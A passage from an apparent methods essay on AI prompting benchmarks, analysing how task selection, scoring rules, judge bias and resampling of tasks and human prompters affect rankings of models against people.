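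Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Claude scored higher on 53 tasks and GPT-6 on 41, with six ties. The correlation between their scores on the same tasks was only 0.42. Random variation between runs explains little of this low correlation, since correcting for it using the published variation within and between tasks would raise the figure to only about 0.44.

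The two models differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, eight in Claude's favour and six in GPT-6's. Claude's overall lead of 3.6 points equals 360 points summed across 100 tasks, and those eight tasks contribute at least 320 of them. Without them, the lead would be 0.4 points or less. A different but equally reasonable choice of tasks could easily have put GPT-6 first.

The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for current models, which excluded tasks that every model solves and probably lowered the correlation. But builders of prompting benchmarks will make similar selections once easy briefs no longer distinguish good prompters from weak ones, so they can't assume that anchors that work for GPT-5.2 and people will work for every other model.

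Here too, the ranking depends on the scoring rule. GPT-6 earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude, but Claude earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6. So GPT-6 is the safer choice for someone who will use the first answer, and Claude is better for someone who can check several. The same distinction applies to prompting, where *AtelierEval* keeps the best of four pictures.

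### What happens if nobody writes a prompt

Language models scored low on constrained tasks. The baseline without a prompter, which pastes the briefs directly into GPT-Image-1, scored 69.6 percent, higher than every language model and the novices but lower than skilled people.

If GPT-5.2 pasted the constrained briefs unchanged and wrote its own prompts for the other tasks, its overall score with GPT-Image-1 under the detailed instructions would rise from 73.4 to 80.5, and skilled people's lead would shrink from 10.1 points to 3.0. Under the plain instructions, GPT-5.2 would then beat novices in all three categories, so no mix of tasks could put the novices ahead.

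A user could get this result by telling the model to copy every requirement word for word. A human lead that depends so much on one missing instruction is weak evidence of a lasting difference in skill. However, this instruction wouldn't work everywhere. With Flux.1 Pro, pasting scored 6 points below GPT-5.2's prompts and 40 points below skilled people's prompts.

The published instructions don't limit the length of the models' prompts. The settings allow up to 4,096 tokens of output, which should be ample for a prompt with 18 constraints, so a length limit probably doesn't explain the missing requirements.

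The rules differed slightly in that people could write their prompts as lists, while the plain instructions told models to use "natural language only" and didn't mention lists. This difference can't be the main cause, because GPT-5.2's constrained score with GPT-Image-1 rose only from 47.2 to 48.1 with the detailed instructions, which allowed lists.

The judge, GPT-5.4, could also bias the results, mainly the quality ratings. Experts set the judge's example ratings and approved the explanations that accompany them, but GPT-5.2 wrote those explanations, so the judge might prefer prompts that read like GPT-5.2's. *AtelierEval* finds no sign that GPT models gain from using OpenAI's image model, but that doesn't test whether the judge favors their prompts. A better check would compare the judge's ratings with the experts' separately for prompts by people and prompts by models.

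### What to report

Benchmark builders should publish the results for every category and image model alongside the overall score, as *AtelierEval* does in its appendix. When the task is given as text, they should also report the pasted baseline, because a prompter who scores below it has made the result worse.

Builders should also choose a few weightings before they see the scores, such as equal numbers of each task type, a mix based on a survey of users, and the mix of a typical design studio. If the same prompter wins under all of them, the ranking is reasonably robust. If not, the mix at which the lead changes is more informative than an overall winner. Readers can compare a claim such as "Novices lead once constrained tasks make up 46 percent of the benchmark" with their own work, provided the builder also states the image model and the share of open-ended tasks.

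Every difference needs a margin of error that covers the choice of tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the 95 percent intervals were between 3.3 and 5.5 points either way when they accounted for drawing a different sample of tasks, but between 0.4 and 1.9 when they accounted only for rerunning the same tasks. Intervals based only on reruns therefore make the results look much more certain than they are. Vrdoljak and colleagues also calculate the difference between two models task by task and resample the tasks 2,000 times, which is more precise than comparing two separate intervals.

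With human prompters, the builder has to resample the people as well as the tasks, because one person's 30 prompts share that person's strengths and habits. If novices' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, a group of 24 has a margin of error of about 4 points from the choice of people alone. Combined with a 3-point margin from the choice of tasks, the total would be about 5 points. GPT-5.2's 5.5-point lead over novices with GPT-Image-1 would then be barely distinguishable from zero, while the skilled people's 10.1-point lead over GPT-5.2 would be clear.

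Finally, the builder should report individual people's scores, adjusted for the tasks each person received. A model that beats the group average may still lose to a third of the group, and a company deciding whether to keep its best prompt writer needs to know how that third performed.
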